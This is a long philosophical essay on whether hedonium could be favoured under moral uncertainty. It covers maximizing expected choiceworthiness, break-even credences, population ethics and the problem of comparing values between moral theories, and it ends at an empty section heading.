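# Hedonium under moral uncertainty: expected choiceworthiness, comparing stakes between theories, and compounded credences

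## Hedonium, theories of well-being, and choice under moral uncertainty

Hedonium is a hypothetical arrangement of matter and energy that produces the most pleasure per unit of resources. Nobody knows how to make it. Philosophers discuss it because some moral theories seem to imply that a civilization able to reach other galaxies should turn those galaxies into hedonium. Many people recoil at this and would rather see the same resources go to happy people with friendships, knowledge, projects and freedom. This report calls that alternative the rich-lives future.

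But few of those people are certain. Suppose someone thinks it unlikely but possible that only pleasure matters. If that is true, hedonium might be better than the rich-lives future by an enormous factor. Under one well-known rule for acting under uncertainty, the stakes count as well as the probability, so this person might have reason to favour hedonium while believing that the case for it is probably mistaken.

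### Orgasmium, hedonium and *Superintelligence*

Hedonium was earlier called "orgasmium". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the word in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), an essay on why human beings care about novelty, where he imagined aliens with no fear of repetition who "collapse themselves into orgasmium". He did not explain the word, so his readers probably knew it. One of them replied that there was no reason not to do the same once other duties, such as preventing suffering elsewhere, had been met. By January 2011, editors of the wiki at LessWrong, the forum that hosts the essay, were distinguishing orgasmium from "utilitronium", which is matter optimized for whatever its maker values (paperclips, if the maker is a machine that values only paperclips) and need not feel anything.

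The earliest documented use of "hedonium" is in Carl Shulman's blog post of 24 March 2012, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* Shulman (2012) defined it as computronium (matter optimized for computing) tuned to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and coined "dolorium" for the counterpart that produces the most pain. The wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, credits him with introducing the term "hedonium".

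The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in *Astronomical Waste* that the accessible universe could sustain a very large population living happy lives. Shulman extended this argument in steps. The Sun puts out far more energy than life on Earth uses, and animal nervous systems use only part of the energy that life uses. Efficient computers could run copies of those nervous systems on much less energy than the originals need. A designer could then strip the software down to the features that generate pleasure. For anyone who adds up all pleasure and subtracts all pain, hedonium and dolorium would determine the total, and everything now alive on Earth would make a negligible difference to it.

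Bostrom took up the word in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on the dangers of advanced AI, and described how a machine trying to maximize pleasure might save computation. It could simulate only the brain's reward circuitry, leaving out memory, sensory perception, executive function and language. It could also model minds coarsely, replace repeated computations with lookups in a stored table, or let many minds share most of their hardware. The machine would make each of these cuts wherever its own definition of pleasure allowed, so a mistaken definition might leave something that feels nothing. Even if the cuts left the pleasure intact, the resulting minds would be very unlike blissful people, because they would remember nothing and recognize nobody.

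### From pleasure in a life to pleasure in the cosmos

Whether such minds are well off depends on which theory of well-being is correct. A theory of well-being is an account of what makes a life go well or badly for the one who lives it. Philosophers usually sort these theories into three families.

According to hedonism, only pleasant and unpleasant experiences are good or bad for someone. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, calls this prudential hedonism. It leaves open whether people in fact pursue only pleasure. For a hedonist, a universe of engineered bliss contains as much well-being as its resources can produce.

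On desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. The value of hedonium then depends on how its minds are designed. Bostrom's stripped-down minds may have no desires to satisfy, whereas a mind with one strong desire to feel exactly as it does would have a very good life.

According to objective-list theories, several goods, typically including friendship, knowledge and achievement, benefit people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Most people who hold such pluralist views also accept that pleasure is good in itself for individuals, and disagree with hedonists only about whether it is the sole such good (Pummer 2017). So a pluralist can grant that hedonium has some value and still think it lacks most of what makes a life worth having.

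The best-known argument against hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give its users any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, and infer that they care about more than how life feels from the inside. The LessWrong essay *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* describes a version closer to hedonium, in which neuroscientists offer maximal pleasure for the rest of an abnormally long life. How much such refusals prove is disputed, since people may simply be wary of machines or attached to the lives they have. This section assumes only that a reasonable person can doubt hedonism without being able to rule it out.

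Hedonism by itself does not recommend hedonium, because it ranks lives, while a decision about the cosmos is a choice between populations. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that ten people enjoy 8 units of pleasure each in one world, and a thousand simple minds enjoy 5 units each in another. Three hedonists could agree about what makes a life go well and still disagree about which world is better. One who adds up the pleasure gets 80 against 5,000 and prefers the thousand minds. One who averages it gets 8 against 5 and prefers the ten people. A third might think that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody who would exist anyway, and would point out that creating the thousand minds does not benefit the ten people.

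The case for hedonium requires total hedonism, which combines hedonism with the claim that the best world has the largest sum of pleasure minus pain. It also requires that the reasons for an option grow in proportion to the value it produces. Someone could accept the sum as a measure of how good a world is and still deny that anyone may kill to increase it.

A scenario in Bostrom's book shows how strict the sum is. He imagines a machine built to do whatever is objectively right, and supposes that the right act is the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine might convert the accessible universe into hedonium. Everybody would probably die, since simulating existing human brains is an inefficient way to produce pleasure. Bostrom would rather keep a preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, and give up the other hundred billion galaxies to hedonium. That would be nearly as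 great a good "in fractional terms", and he thinks the choice is compatible with giving morality great weight.

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objected that the choice affects only the Milky Way, so the hedonium everywhere else has no bearing on it. In his illustrative numbers, a preserve might mean 10^24 thriving beings where there could have been 10^45 happier ones. He wondered whether the appeal to fractions was any better than excusing a murder on the ground that seven billion other people are still alive. Haggstrom shared Bostrom's preference, but his objection is sound on total hedonism. This is because on a total view, as Baker (2024) describes in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, each added being with a good life improves the world, and the improvement does not shrink as the numbers grow. A galaxy of hedonium therefore adds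 as much value when a hundred billion others already exist as it would alone.

### Credence, choiceworthiness and the rule

Nobody is entitled to be sure that total hedonism is true, or that it is false. Philosophers describe how confident someone is in a claim with a credence, a degree of belief from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). People have credences about facts, such as whether it will rain, and also about moral claims. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) gives the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice is morally uncertain if she knows exactly what the money would do in either case but not how strong her duties to distant strangers are. Catholic theologians argued over related questions from the sixteenth century to the eighteenth, but when MacAskill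 and colleagues wrote, they counted only one modern book and fewer than twenty articles that dealt with the subject at length.

Their framework has two ingredients. One is a credence in each moral theory, which may be the credence a person actually has or the one that his or her evidence supports (they leave this open). The other is choiceworthiness: how strong the reasons for an option are, according to a given moral theory. The rule they take as their default is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, or MEC. Multiply each theory's score for an option by one's credence in the theory, add up the products, and choose the option with the highest total. For an option A and theories T₁ to Tₙ:

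Expected choiceworthiness of A = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

Here C(T₁) is the credence in the first theory and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that theory. The rule applies only if each theory's scores measure how much better one option is than another, rather than just ranking them, and only if the scores of different theories share a unit.

In Baker's example, an agent has a credence of one third in Kantian deontology, on which lying violates a fundamental duty, and two thirds in classical utilitarianism, on which she should do whatever produces the most happiness. A lie would spare everyone a trivial social awkwardness. Baker stresses that the scores he assigns are only illustrative.

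| Option | Kantian deontology (credence 1/3) | Classical utilitarianism (credence 2/3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 | −32 |

For truth-telling the sum is (1/3 × 10) + (2/3 × 1) = 4, and for lying it is (1/3 × −100) + (2/3 × 2) = −32. Although she thinks lying is twice as likely to be right as telling the truth, she should tell the truth because the stakes are much higher if Kant is right. The result also depends on the common unit. Dividing both Kantian scores by 100 changes nothing within Kantian ethics, but the totals become 0.7 for truth-telling and 1.0 for lying, so she should lie.

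### The case for the rule

The main support for MEC is an analogy with uncertainty about facts. The standard example is Frank Jackson's, with numbers from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. A doctor, Jill, is treating a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. If a partial cure is worth 90, a full cure 100 and a death −100, drug A has an expected value of 90, and B and C each have an expected value of 0. Jill should prescribe A, though she is certain that it is not the best drug for him. If she instead chose a drug most likely to be the best, she would prescribe B or C and risk killing him.

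MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, compare a medical case with a moral one of the same structure. In the moral case, Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, Anne, who is human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. Giving Anne all of it leaves her at a welfare level of 50, and Charlotte dies. Giving Charlotte all of it leaves her at 100, and Anne dies. Splitting the vial leaves both at 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. If we score each option by the welfare that counts (a calculation added here for illustration), treating only Anne scores 50 on either view. Treating only Charlotte scores 0 or 100, averaging 50, and splitting scores 49 or 98, averaging 73.5. Splitting is slightly wrong on either view, but each alternative risks a grave wrong. MacAskill and Ord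 conclude that Susan would be reckless not to split the vial, just as the doctor in the medical case would be reckless to gamble.

This shows that probabilities and stakes should both matter, but it doesn't fully establish MEC. Expected-utility theory, the orthodox theory of choice under factual uncertainty, allows risk aversion, so someone could apply it to moral uncertainty and still discount long shots somewhat. Maximizing expected value also has well-known problems with tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, and MEC has the same problems.

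The natural rival to maximizing expected choiceworthiness is to follow whichever theory one finds most likely, a rule MacAskill and Ord call My Favorite Theory. This rule appears to block the argument for hedonium, but its verdicts depend on how one counts theories. In one of their examples, Sophie has 60 percent credence in utilitarianism and 40 percent in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten, so under this rule she should kill. She then learns that her utilitarianism comes in two subtly different versions and gives each 30 percent. The theory that forbids killing is now her favorite, so she should not kill, even though the two versions of utilitarianism agree about this case.

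Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman repaired this by counting theories as one only if a person is certain never to face a case in which they differ. MacAskill and Ord reply with the example of Tracy, who is 98 percent sure that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. She is unsure how much more, so her credence is divided among 98 precise versions of that view at 1 percent each. Utilitarianism has the remaining 2 percent, so Tracy must follow it, even though the rule seemed to protect people from theories they think improbable.

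### The denial that moral uncertainty matters

Elizabeth Harman, in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (2015), and Brian Weatherson, in *Normative Externalism* (2019), hold that what people ought to do depends on the moral truth and on the facts, or on their evidence about the facts, but not on their credences in moral theories. On this view, called externalism about moral uncertainty, anyone deciding the fate of the galaxies ought to choose hedonium if total hedonism (with its link from value to action) is true and ought not to if it is false. A 5 percent credence in total hedonism would be irrelevant to the choice.

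Harman worries about people who hold terrible moral views. If people ought to act on their moral credences, a man certain that he must murder for his family's honour would be acting as he ought in doing so, and would seem to escape blame. Weatherson objects to the motive behind moral hedging. A driver who slows down before a blind bend cares about whoever may be crossing, whereas a person who hedges between moral theories seems to care about doing right, whatever that turns out to be. Weatherson thinks a good person cares directly about honesty or other people's welfare.

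Defenders of MEC can fairly reply that, although in one sense Jill ought to prescribe the drug that will cure her patient, she cannot act on that instruction because she does not know which drug that is. Most philosophers accept a further sense of "ought" that takes her ignorance into account. Telling Susan to do what is right given the medical facts is equally unhelpful. An externalist who accepts the second sense for factual ignorance but not for moral ignorance needs to explain the difference. MacAskill and Ord also describe Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and a vegetarian risotto equally and thinks that animal suffering probably has no moral weight. The risotto is not worse on any theory she takes seriously, and it is better on one of them, so she seems to make some kind of mistake if she orders the foie gras.

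Harman's murderer is a weaker objection if the credences that count are those the evidence supports, since no evidence supports certainty in his code. Hedging also does not always show a fixation on rightness as such, because Jane may be moved by the thought that the goose's suffering matters. Weatherson's point is harder to dismiss when someone gives weight to a theory that does not move him at all, and total hedonism is such a theory for many people. Still, MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether the "ought" in question is moral or rational. An externalist about morality can accept that a conscientious person who does not know the moral truth still needs a sensible way to choose.

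Suppose such a person has to choose between hedonium and the rich-lives future, and thinks total hedonism is probably false. Baker's agent followed a theory to which she gave one chance in three, but only social awkwardness was at stake. Once the two theories share a scale, it is easy to calculate how much credence in total hedonism would be enough to favor hedonium. It is harder to say whether a theory that a person thinks is probably false should be able to decide the future of the cosmos.

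## The expected-value argument for hedonium at low credence

Philosophers have mostly discussed the parts of the case for hedonium one at a time. Put together, the argument has five premises.

1. People who are unsure which moral theory is true should maximize expected choiceworthiness (MEC).
2. Total hedonism and its rivals share a scale, so it makes sense to say that more is at stake on one than on another.
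3. On each of these theories, value grows in proportion to resources. Two galaxies used in the same way are worth twice as much as one.
4. On total hedonism, hedonium is k times as good as a rich-lives future that uses the same resources, and k is much greater than 1.
5. The chooser's credence in total hedonism, p, is above a break-even credence, which falls as k rises.

The chooser should therefore favour hedonium over the rich-lives future, even if she thinks total hedonism is probably false. The argument also assumes that the finished product would be conscious and would feel the pleasure its designers intended. Doubts about this weaken the argument, but its structure is easier to see if we assume for now that the design works.

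A shared scale is easier to defend here than for moral theories in general. *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism* concedes that comparing utilitarianism with Kantian ethics seems impossible, because their notions of value are so different. But hedonists and people who think well-being consists in getting what one wants are both talking about what is good for individuals. Pleasure is good on the first view and neutral on the second, so it makes sense to say that hedonism assigns it the higher value. This doesn't tell us how much higher, which matters a great deal below.

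The claim that k is large depends on the difference between making pleasure and making happy people. The forum post *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* warns that these goals will probably diverge, so anyone who wants as many happy lives as possible should not be a hedonic utilitarian. A total hedonist would see most of the resources that sustain friendships and projects as overhead. Nobody knows how much pleasure could be produced without friendships and projects, so the values of k below are stipulated.

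### The break-even credence

Suppose that the rich-lives future, made from all available resources, is worth 1 on both total hedonism and the rival theory. Then hedonium is worth k on total hedonism. Suppose hedonium is worth 0 on the rival theory, the same as empty space. The chooser has credence p in total hedonism and 1 − p in the rival.

Expected choiceworthiness of hedonium = (p × k) + ((1 − p) × 0) = p × k

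Expected choiceworthiness of the rich-lives future = (p × 1) + ((1 − p) × 1) = 1

Hedonium wins when p × k is greater than 1, which is to say when p is greater than 1/k.

| Value ratio k | Break-even credence in total hedonism |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

If k is 1,000, someone who wants to keep the rich-lives future has to be more than 99.9 percent sure that total hedonism is false. With a credence of 0.2 percent in total hedonism, hedonium scores 2 and the rich-lives future scores 1. These thresholds depend on both theories assigning the rich-lives future the same value, and other ways of fixing the scale give very different thresholds.

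### Why the size of the universe cancels out

This argument does not depend on the future being enormous. Suppose there are R galaxies to fill, and measure value in galaxies' worth of rich lives. Hedonium then has an expected value of p × k × R, and the rich-lives future has an expected value of R. Dividing both by R leaves p × k against 1, as before. With k at 1,000 and p at 0.2 percent, hedonium wins by 2 to 1 if there is one galaxy and by 40 billion to 20 billion if there are 20 billion. The threshold would be the same for a civilization confined to a single planet.

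Total hedonism has an advantage over a rival that also adds up value galaxy by galaxy because it allows far more value per unit of resources, not because the universe is large. The size of the universe affects how much value a mistake would lose, and so how much effort the choice deserves, but not which option has the higher expected value.

Linear theories, on which value is proportional to resources, also rule out compromise. Suppose the chooser gives a fraction f of the resources to hedonium and the rest to rich lives. The expected choiceworthiness is 1 + f × (pk − 1). This rises with f if pk is above 1, so the best choice is f = 1, and falls with f if pk is below 1, so the best choice is f = 0. If k is 1,000, the chooser should give hedonium nothing at a credence of 0.09 percent and everything at 0.11 percent. This rule doesn't support Bostrom's suggestion that humanity keep the Milky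 Way as a preserve, because the same calculation applies to our galaxy as to distant ones.

Both results change if value on the rival theory stops growing at some point. Suppose that, on that theory, rich lives in the first million galaxies matter fully and rich lives beyond them add nothing. If the chooser must use all 20 billion galaxies in one way, hedonium has the higher expected choiceworthiness once her credence in total hedonism exceeds about 1 in 20 million, rather than 1 in 1,000. If she may divide them and pk is below 1, then under MEC she should keep a million galaxies for rich lives and turn the rest into hedonium, since more rich lives would add nothing on the rival theory and even a tiny credence in total hedonism favours hedonium. A theory on which value stops growing early therefore has much less influence on the choice between whole futures, but when division is possible,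 a small share of the galaxies is enough to satisfy it.

### Where numbers do decide

The best-developed example of scale deciding a question under moral uncertainty comes from population ethics, not from work on hedonium. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) asked what someone should do if they are unsure how to rank outcomes that contain different numbers of people. They used the expected moral value approach, which applies MEC's weighting to theories about which outcomes are better. The theories they considered include the Total View, which adds up the well-being in an outcome, and the Average View, which averages it. They also considered person-affecting views, on which only some people count, such as those who already exist or those who will exist whatever we choose, and variable-value views, on which additional people add less and less value as the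 population grows.

Suppose we add one person with a well-being of 10 to a population whose average is 50 (the figures are invented). On the Total View this is an improvement of 10, however many people there are. On the Average View it is a loss that shrinks as the population grows: the average drops by 0.4 if there were 99 people before and by 0.004 if there were 9,999. On person-affecting views the addition makes no difference. If the credence in the Total View is above zero and the scale for comparing the two views does not change with the population, the gain on the Total View will outweigh the loss on the Average View in a large enough population. Greaves and Ord describe this as the Total View "overpowering" its rivals.

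Their numerical example is about extinction. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people born each century and each living a hundred years, for a total of 70 trillion future lives. The present generation could reduce the probability of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if it gave up 0.1 percent of its lifetime well-being. On the Total View, the lower risk adds 700 million lives in expectation and the sacrifice loses the equivalent of 7 million, so the net gain is 99 times the loss. On a person-affecting view there is only the loss. Making the sacrifice therefore has higher expected value than not making it if the chooser's credence in the Total View is more than about 1 percent of her credence in person-affecting views.

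Space settlement gives a more lopsided result. Greaves and Ord imagined 100,000 settled planets, each lasting 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. Settlement would reduce present people's quality of life by a tenth for a century. The Total View then favours settlement 100 million times as strongly as a person-affecting view opposes it, so a credence of about 1 in 100 million in the Total View is enough to favour settling. They thought the result would hold with much less favourable numbers, such as ten settlements lasting 1,000 years each. By the same arithmetic, the ratio is then about 50, and a credence of roughly 2 percent is enough.

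They stated several limits to the result. They left out theories on which some outcomes cannot be compared or are ranked in a circle. Their figures assume that the Total View and a person-affecting view assign the same value to a change in an existing person's well-being. They wrote that "all bets are off" on scales designed to give each theory an equal say. They also noted that a rival theory could avoid being overpowered only if its objection grew without limit as the population grew. Their example was a "Reverse Total View", on which every outcome has minus its value on the Total View, and they dismissed it as completely implausible.

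Yet many opponents of hedonium meet this condition without holding such a strange view. For someone who adds up the value of rich lives, the loss grows in proportion to the number of galaxies used for hedonium. Greaves and Ord's result therefore supports expanding a happy population against views that are indifferent to expansion, but it doesn't help total hedonism against a theory that favours just as much expansion with different inhabitants.

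Critical-level views complicate the argument further. On these views, adding a person improves the world only if her well-being is above some threshold, and makes it worse if it is below. The value of a population is the sum, over all lives, of well-being minus the threshold. Like the Total View, these views are linear in numbers, so increasing the population does not make the Total View outweigh them. Credence spread over several critical-level views works like credence in a single view whose threshold is their credence-weighted average. In Greaves and Ord's example, 40 percent credence in the Total View, which has a threshold of zero, and 10 percent in a view with threshold α amount to 50 percent credence in a view with threshold α/5.

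In their settlement case this rarely matters, because settlers' lifetime well-being would probably be well above any plausible threshold. But hedonium might consist of minds that last only a moment, and Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out in *No Easy Eutopia* that a future of happy but very short-lived beings might have negative value on a critical-level view. Suppose each such mind has a lifetime well-being of 1 and α is 10. The combined threshold is 2, so every mind the chooser adds counts as a loss, even though she has four times as much credence in the Total View as in its rival. A designer could avoid this by building minds that last for millions of years, if a long stretch of unvarying bliss counts as one life. But on a critical-level view, whether the project is good or terrible could depend on where one hedonium mind ends and another begins.

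Greaves and Ord also asked whether their conclusions are a reason to reject the expected-value approach. They thought that a theory with low credence should not always determine what we do, and that nobody should set cats on fire because of a minuscule credence that it would be extremely good. They argued that their own cases differ because an honest enquirer should probably have at least 1 percent credence in the Total and Critical Level views, and because the recommendations overturn only mild preferences. Both defences are weaker for hedonium. Total hedonism is a narrower claim than the Total View, so it deserves less credence, and replacing every possible person with engineered bliss would overturn strong preferences.

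### One best use for everything

Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay is mainly about how hard it would be for humanity to reach a future nearly as good as the best one it could achieve, and they argue that it would be very hard on linear theories. If value is linear, each parcel of space, time and matter contributes independently to the total. Some arrangement must then yield the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. That arrangement might be an entire planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. For a total hedonist, it would be Shulman's hedonium.

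Achieving most of the possible value on such theories requires scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that our civilization could affect 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. They also expect the best uses of resources to be far better than nearly all the others, so scale is not enough. They offer some evidence from human experience, including a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. That is weak evidence about what engineered minds could feel, and they call such surveys preliminary. If they are right about the general pattern, though, a universe full of free and happy people could count as a near-total failure on a linear theory. With k at 1,000, a total hedonist would say the rich-lives future achieves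 0.1 percent of the available value. An objective-list theorist might judge a universe of "happiness machines" just as harshly.

Their reasoning also exposes a gap in the argument for hedonium. Utilitronium, the most efficient arrangement for producing value, can be designed to suit any theory of value, not just total hedonism. For a desire theorist, it might consist of tiny minds with strong and easily satisfied desires. For a list theorist, it might realize friendship and knowledge with fewer resources than human society uses. Suppose a third option, a future optimized for the rival theory, is worth nothing on total hedonism and m on the rival theory, on which the rich-lives future is worth 1. Hedonium beats this option only if p × k is greater than (1 − p) × m. If m is as large as k, hedonium needs a credence above 50 percent. The thresholds in the table are low because they come from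 comparing the hedonist's optimum with a future that is ordinary by the standards of both theories.

A defender of hedonium can answer that pleasure may take unusually few resources to produce. Perhaps a feeling needs only a simple process, whereas friendship requires at least two minds with histories, so that m would be much smaller than k. This is possible, but it is a claim about consciousness and engineering that does not follow from any moral theory. The comparison with rich lives still matters, because people care about rich lives and may never want an optimized version of them. But someone who applies MEC consistently cannot exclude the rival's best option just because it looks as strange as hedonium.

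Hedonists also might not value resources linearly. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, considers the possibility that classical utilitarians would pursue infinite value or try to bargain with civilizations elsewhere that control far more resources. They would try the most promising approaches first, so each additional galaxy would be worth less to them. The best use of most galaxies might then not be hedonium, though it would probably be something just as specialized.

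### Which rival theories oppose hedonium

The rival theory so far has given hedonium no value, but many alternatives to hedonism count pleasure as one good among several. Suppose a list theorist adds up the goods, and pleasure accounts for a tenth of the value of a rich life while friendship, knowledge and achievement account for the rest. Let the rich-lives future be worth 1. Hedonium contains k times as much pleasure and none of the other goods, so it is worth 0.1 × k. If k is 1,000, hedonium is worth 100, and the list theorist should prefer it even if she is certain that hedonism is false.

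Credence in additive list theories therefore also supports hedonium, so counting only convinced hedonists understates that support. Suppose a chooser has 0.05 percent credence in total hedonism, which is half the break-even figure when k is 1,000. If she has another 1 percent in the additive list theory just described and the rest in theories on which hedonium is worthless, hedonium scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, which exceeds the break-even score of 1.

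List theorists who dislike this conclusion can deny that the goods simply add up. They might hold that pleasure is valuable only when it comes with other things, for example when someone enjoys a real friendship. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be more like a product than a sum, with happiness, autonomy and diversity among the factors. If autonomy is zero, the product is zero, however much happiness there is. This objection to hedonium holds for any k. But it also implies that a newborn's contentment is worthless because she has no autonomy, which seems wrong. On a less strict version, isolated pleasure has a little value, and a large k can then make the value of hedonium large.

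Desire theorists oppose hedonium unless its minds want the pleasure they get. Hedonists can also disagree with each other about it. *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism* describes someone unsure whether to treat all pleasures alike or to follow John Stuart Mill, who gave more weight to the pleasures of art and thought. In its example, a museum visit scores 10 and a spa visit 2 on Mill's view, while the museum scores 4 and the spa 5 on the other view. If she gives the two views equal credence, the museum averages 7 and the spa 3.5, so she should go to the museum. A follower of Mill could think only pleasure matters and still reject a universe of simple bliss, because minds without memory or language may be unable to have the pleasures of art and thought.

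Theories that give extra weight to suffering might favour hedonium for a different reason. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, argues that the value of preventing human extinction depends on how one divides credence between totalism and asymmetric views. Greaves and Ord's list does not include asymmetric views. Someone who thinks pain counts far more than pleasure might prefer a universe of minds that cannot suffer to the rich-lives future, which contains grief and illness. She might also prefer an empty universe to either.

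The strongest opposition comes from theories on which hedonium is positively bad. Suppose hedonium is worth −b on the rival theory, where b = 1 means it is as bad as the rich-lives future is good. Hedonium then scores pk − (1 − p)b, which exceeds 1 only when p > (1 + b)/(k + b).

| How bad hedonium is on the rival theory (b) | Break-even credence when k = 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.2% |
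| 10 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 9.2% |
| 1,000 | 50.05% |

Moderate disapproval of hedonium hardly matters, since making hedonium as bad as rich lives are good only doubles a very small threshold credence. The threshold reaches the credence a sympathetic doubter might have only if the badness of hedonium approaches the size of k. Critical-level views can make hedonium that bad if it consists of vast numbers of very short lives, because they count each of those lives as a loss.

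The badness also has to grow with the number of galaxies. Suppose the rival theorist objects that building hedonium would involve killing everyone on Earth, which she considers as bad as losing a million galaxies of rich lives. Divided among 20 billion galaxies, that badness is 0.00005 per galaxy, and the threshold stays at about 0.1 percent. If she holds instead that no amount of value could justify the killing, the formula can't represent her view with a finite number. She could also accept hedonium in uninhabited galaxies, and then the killing gives her no reason to prefer rich lives there.

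## Putting hedonism and its rivals on one scale

The break-even credence of 0.1 percent assumes that the rich-lives future is worth 1 on both total hedonism and the rival theory, which neither theory requires. Suppose a total hedonist gives an empty universe a value of 0, the rich-lives future 1 and hedonium 1,000. These numbers describe how she would choose between gambles. She is indifferent between the rich-lives future for certain and a gamble with 1 chance in 1,000 of hedonium and otherwise an empty universe. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that numbers like these can represent any preferences between gambles that meet a few conditions.

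The numbers represent only how large one difference in value is compared with another. Multiplying them all by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, therefore doesn't change the hedonist's choices, just as converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how hot it is. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation. Values of 0, 0.001 and 1 describe this hedonist as well as 0, 1 and 1,000 do.

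The change matters, though, to someone who is unsure about hedonism. With 0.2 percent credence in total hedonism, she favours hedonium by 2 to 1 if the hedonist values are 1 and 1,000. If they are 0.001 and 1, and the rival theory's values stay the same, hedonium loses by 0.002 to about 0.998, and she would need just over 50 percent credence in hedonism to favour hedonium. Philosophers call the question of how to scale theories' values against each other the problem of intertheoretic comparison.

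We can express the comparison between the two theories as a single number, w, which is the value of the rich-lives future on the rival theory, measured in units where that future is worth 1 on total hedonism. Hedonium is still worth k on total hedonism and nothing on the rival theory.

Expected choiceworthiness of hedonium = p × k

Expected choiceworthiness of the rich-lives future = p + (1 − p) × w

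Hedonium has the higher expected choiceworthiness when p is greater than w/(k − 1 + w). With k at 1,000, the threshold is 0.1 percent if w is 1, about 1 percent if w is 10, and about 50 percent if w is 1,000. The argument for hedonium therefore needs a reason to think w is small. All the figures for hedonium here are illustrations and don't come from the philosophers discussed.

### The case against any comparison

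Some philosophers think that w has no correct value. James Hudson raised the difficulty in 1989 and Edward Gracely in 1996. Hedden's *Does MITE Make Right?* illustrates it with an agent who is unsure whether the total or the average view is correct. A policy would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If she measures value by total happiness on the total view and by average happiness on the average view, MEC favours the policy unless she is more than 99.9999999916 percent confident in the average view.

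Hedden thinks this is crazy. The agent could multiply all the values on the average view by some large number, but that would only change how big the population increase must be before the total view determines her choice. Nothing in the two views settles where that point should be. Hedden notes that we have more evidence when we compare two people's suffering, because their biology is similar. If two patients protest equally loudly during the same operation and show similar neural activity, they probably suffer to a similar degree. It is not obvious that any comparable evidence exists for moral theories.

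With hedonium, the threshold does not depend on the size of the universe, because value is proportional to resources on both theories. But w is as hard to justify as Hedden's multiplier.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend a version of My Favorite Theory, are also sceptics about comparison. Riedener (2015), in *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty*, argues that being unable to compare the stakes does not justify considering only the probabilities. Suppose that nobody can compare the value of art with the value of philosophy. One gamble offers a 60 percent chance of good philosophy and a 40 percent chance of bad art. Another offers a 60 percent chance of bad philosophy and a 40 percent chance of good art. If the values are incomparable, neither gamble is better, even though philosophy is the likelier outcome in both. By the same reasoning, a sceptic who is 60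 percent confident in a rival of hedonism should not let the likelier theory decide, and should conclude that neither hedonium nor the rich-lives future is better in light of her uncertainty.

Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, presents impossibility results to show that expected choiceworthiness is undefined on reasonable and extremely minimal definitions of a moral theory. He also concludes that any theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty must generate pathological results. If he is right, a defender of maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) would have to reject his definitions, and switching to another rule would not solve the problem. But his results would not favour rich lives over hedonium.

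### Cases where the stakes plainly differ

MacAskill and colleagues answer the general sceptic with pairs of theories that seem easy to compare. One pair is two versions of utilitarianism that differ only in whether animals count. Suppose a world contains 100 humans and 800 animals, and an animal's life, if it counts, is worth half as much as a human's. The world is worth 100 on the humans-only version and 500 on the other. Someone who became convinced that animals count would naturally think that the world contained more value than she had realized, not that humans were less important.

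Rank alone cannot explain why people who are unsure about animal rights seem to have reason to avoid factory-farmed chicken even if they think that eating it is probably fine. That reason depends on how wrong eating it would be if they are mistaken. This counts against a sceptic who says that judgments of wrongness are only about rank, so that someone who decides that eating meat is a grave wrong has perhaps just moved it from worse than jaywalking to worse than lying.

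In Riedener's more extreme example, someone has 99.9 percent credence in utilitarianism and 0.1 percent in a version that ignores animals. She can give an enormous number of animals either long, happy lives or long lives of agony, but if she chooses the happy lives, one person will suffer a pinprick. A sceptic who denies that stakes can ever be compared between theories has to say that neither choice is better in light of her uncertainty. Riedener argues that this is very hard to believe, and that some comparisons must therefore be possible.

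This leaves open which theories we can compare. Tarsney argues in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* that even if we cannot compare utilitarianism with an absolute ban on killing, that is no reason to avoid comparing theories that have more in common. Krister Bykvist, one of MacAskill's co-authors, counts theories of well-being among the easier cases because they share a notion of value, but that does not settle how much more or less is at stake if hedonism is true than if a rival theory is.

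### Anchoring on a life or on a pleasure

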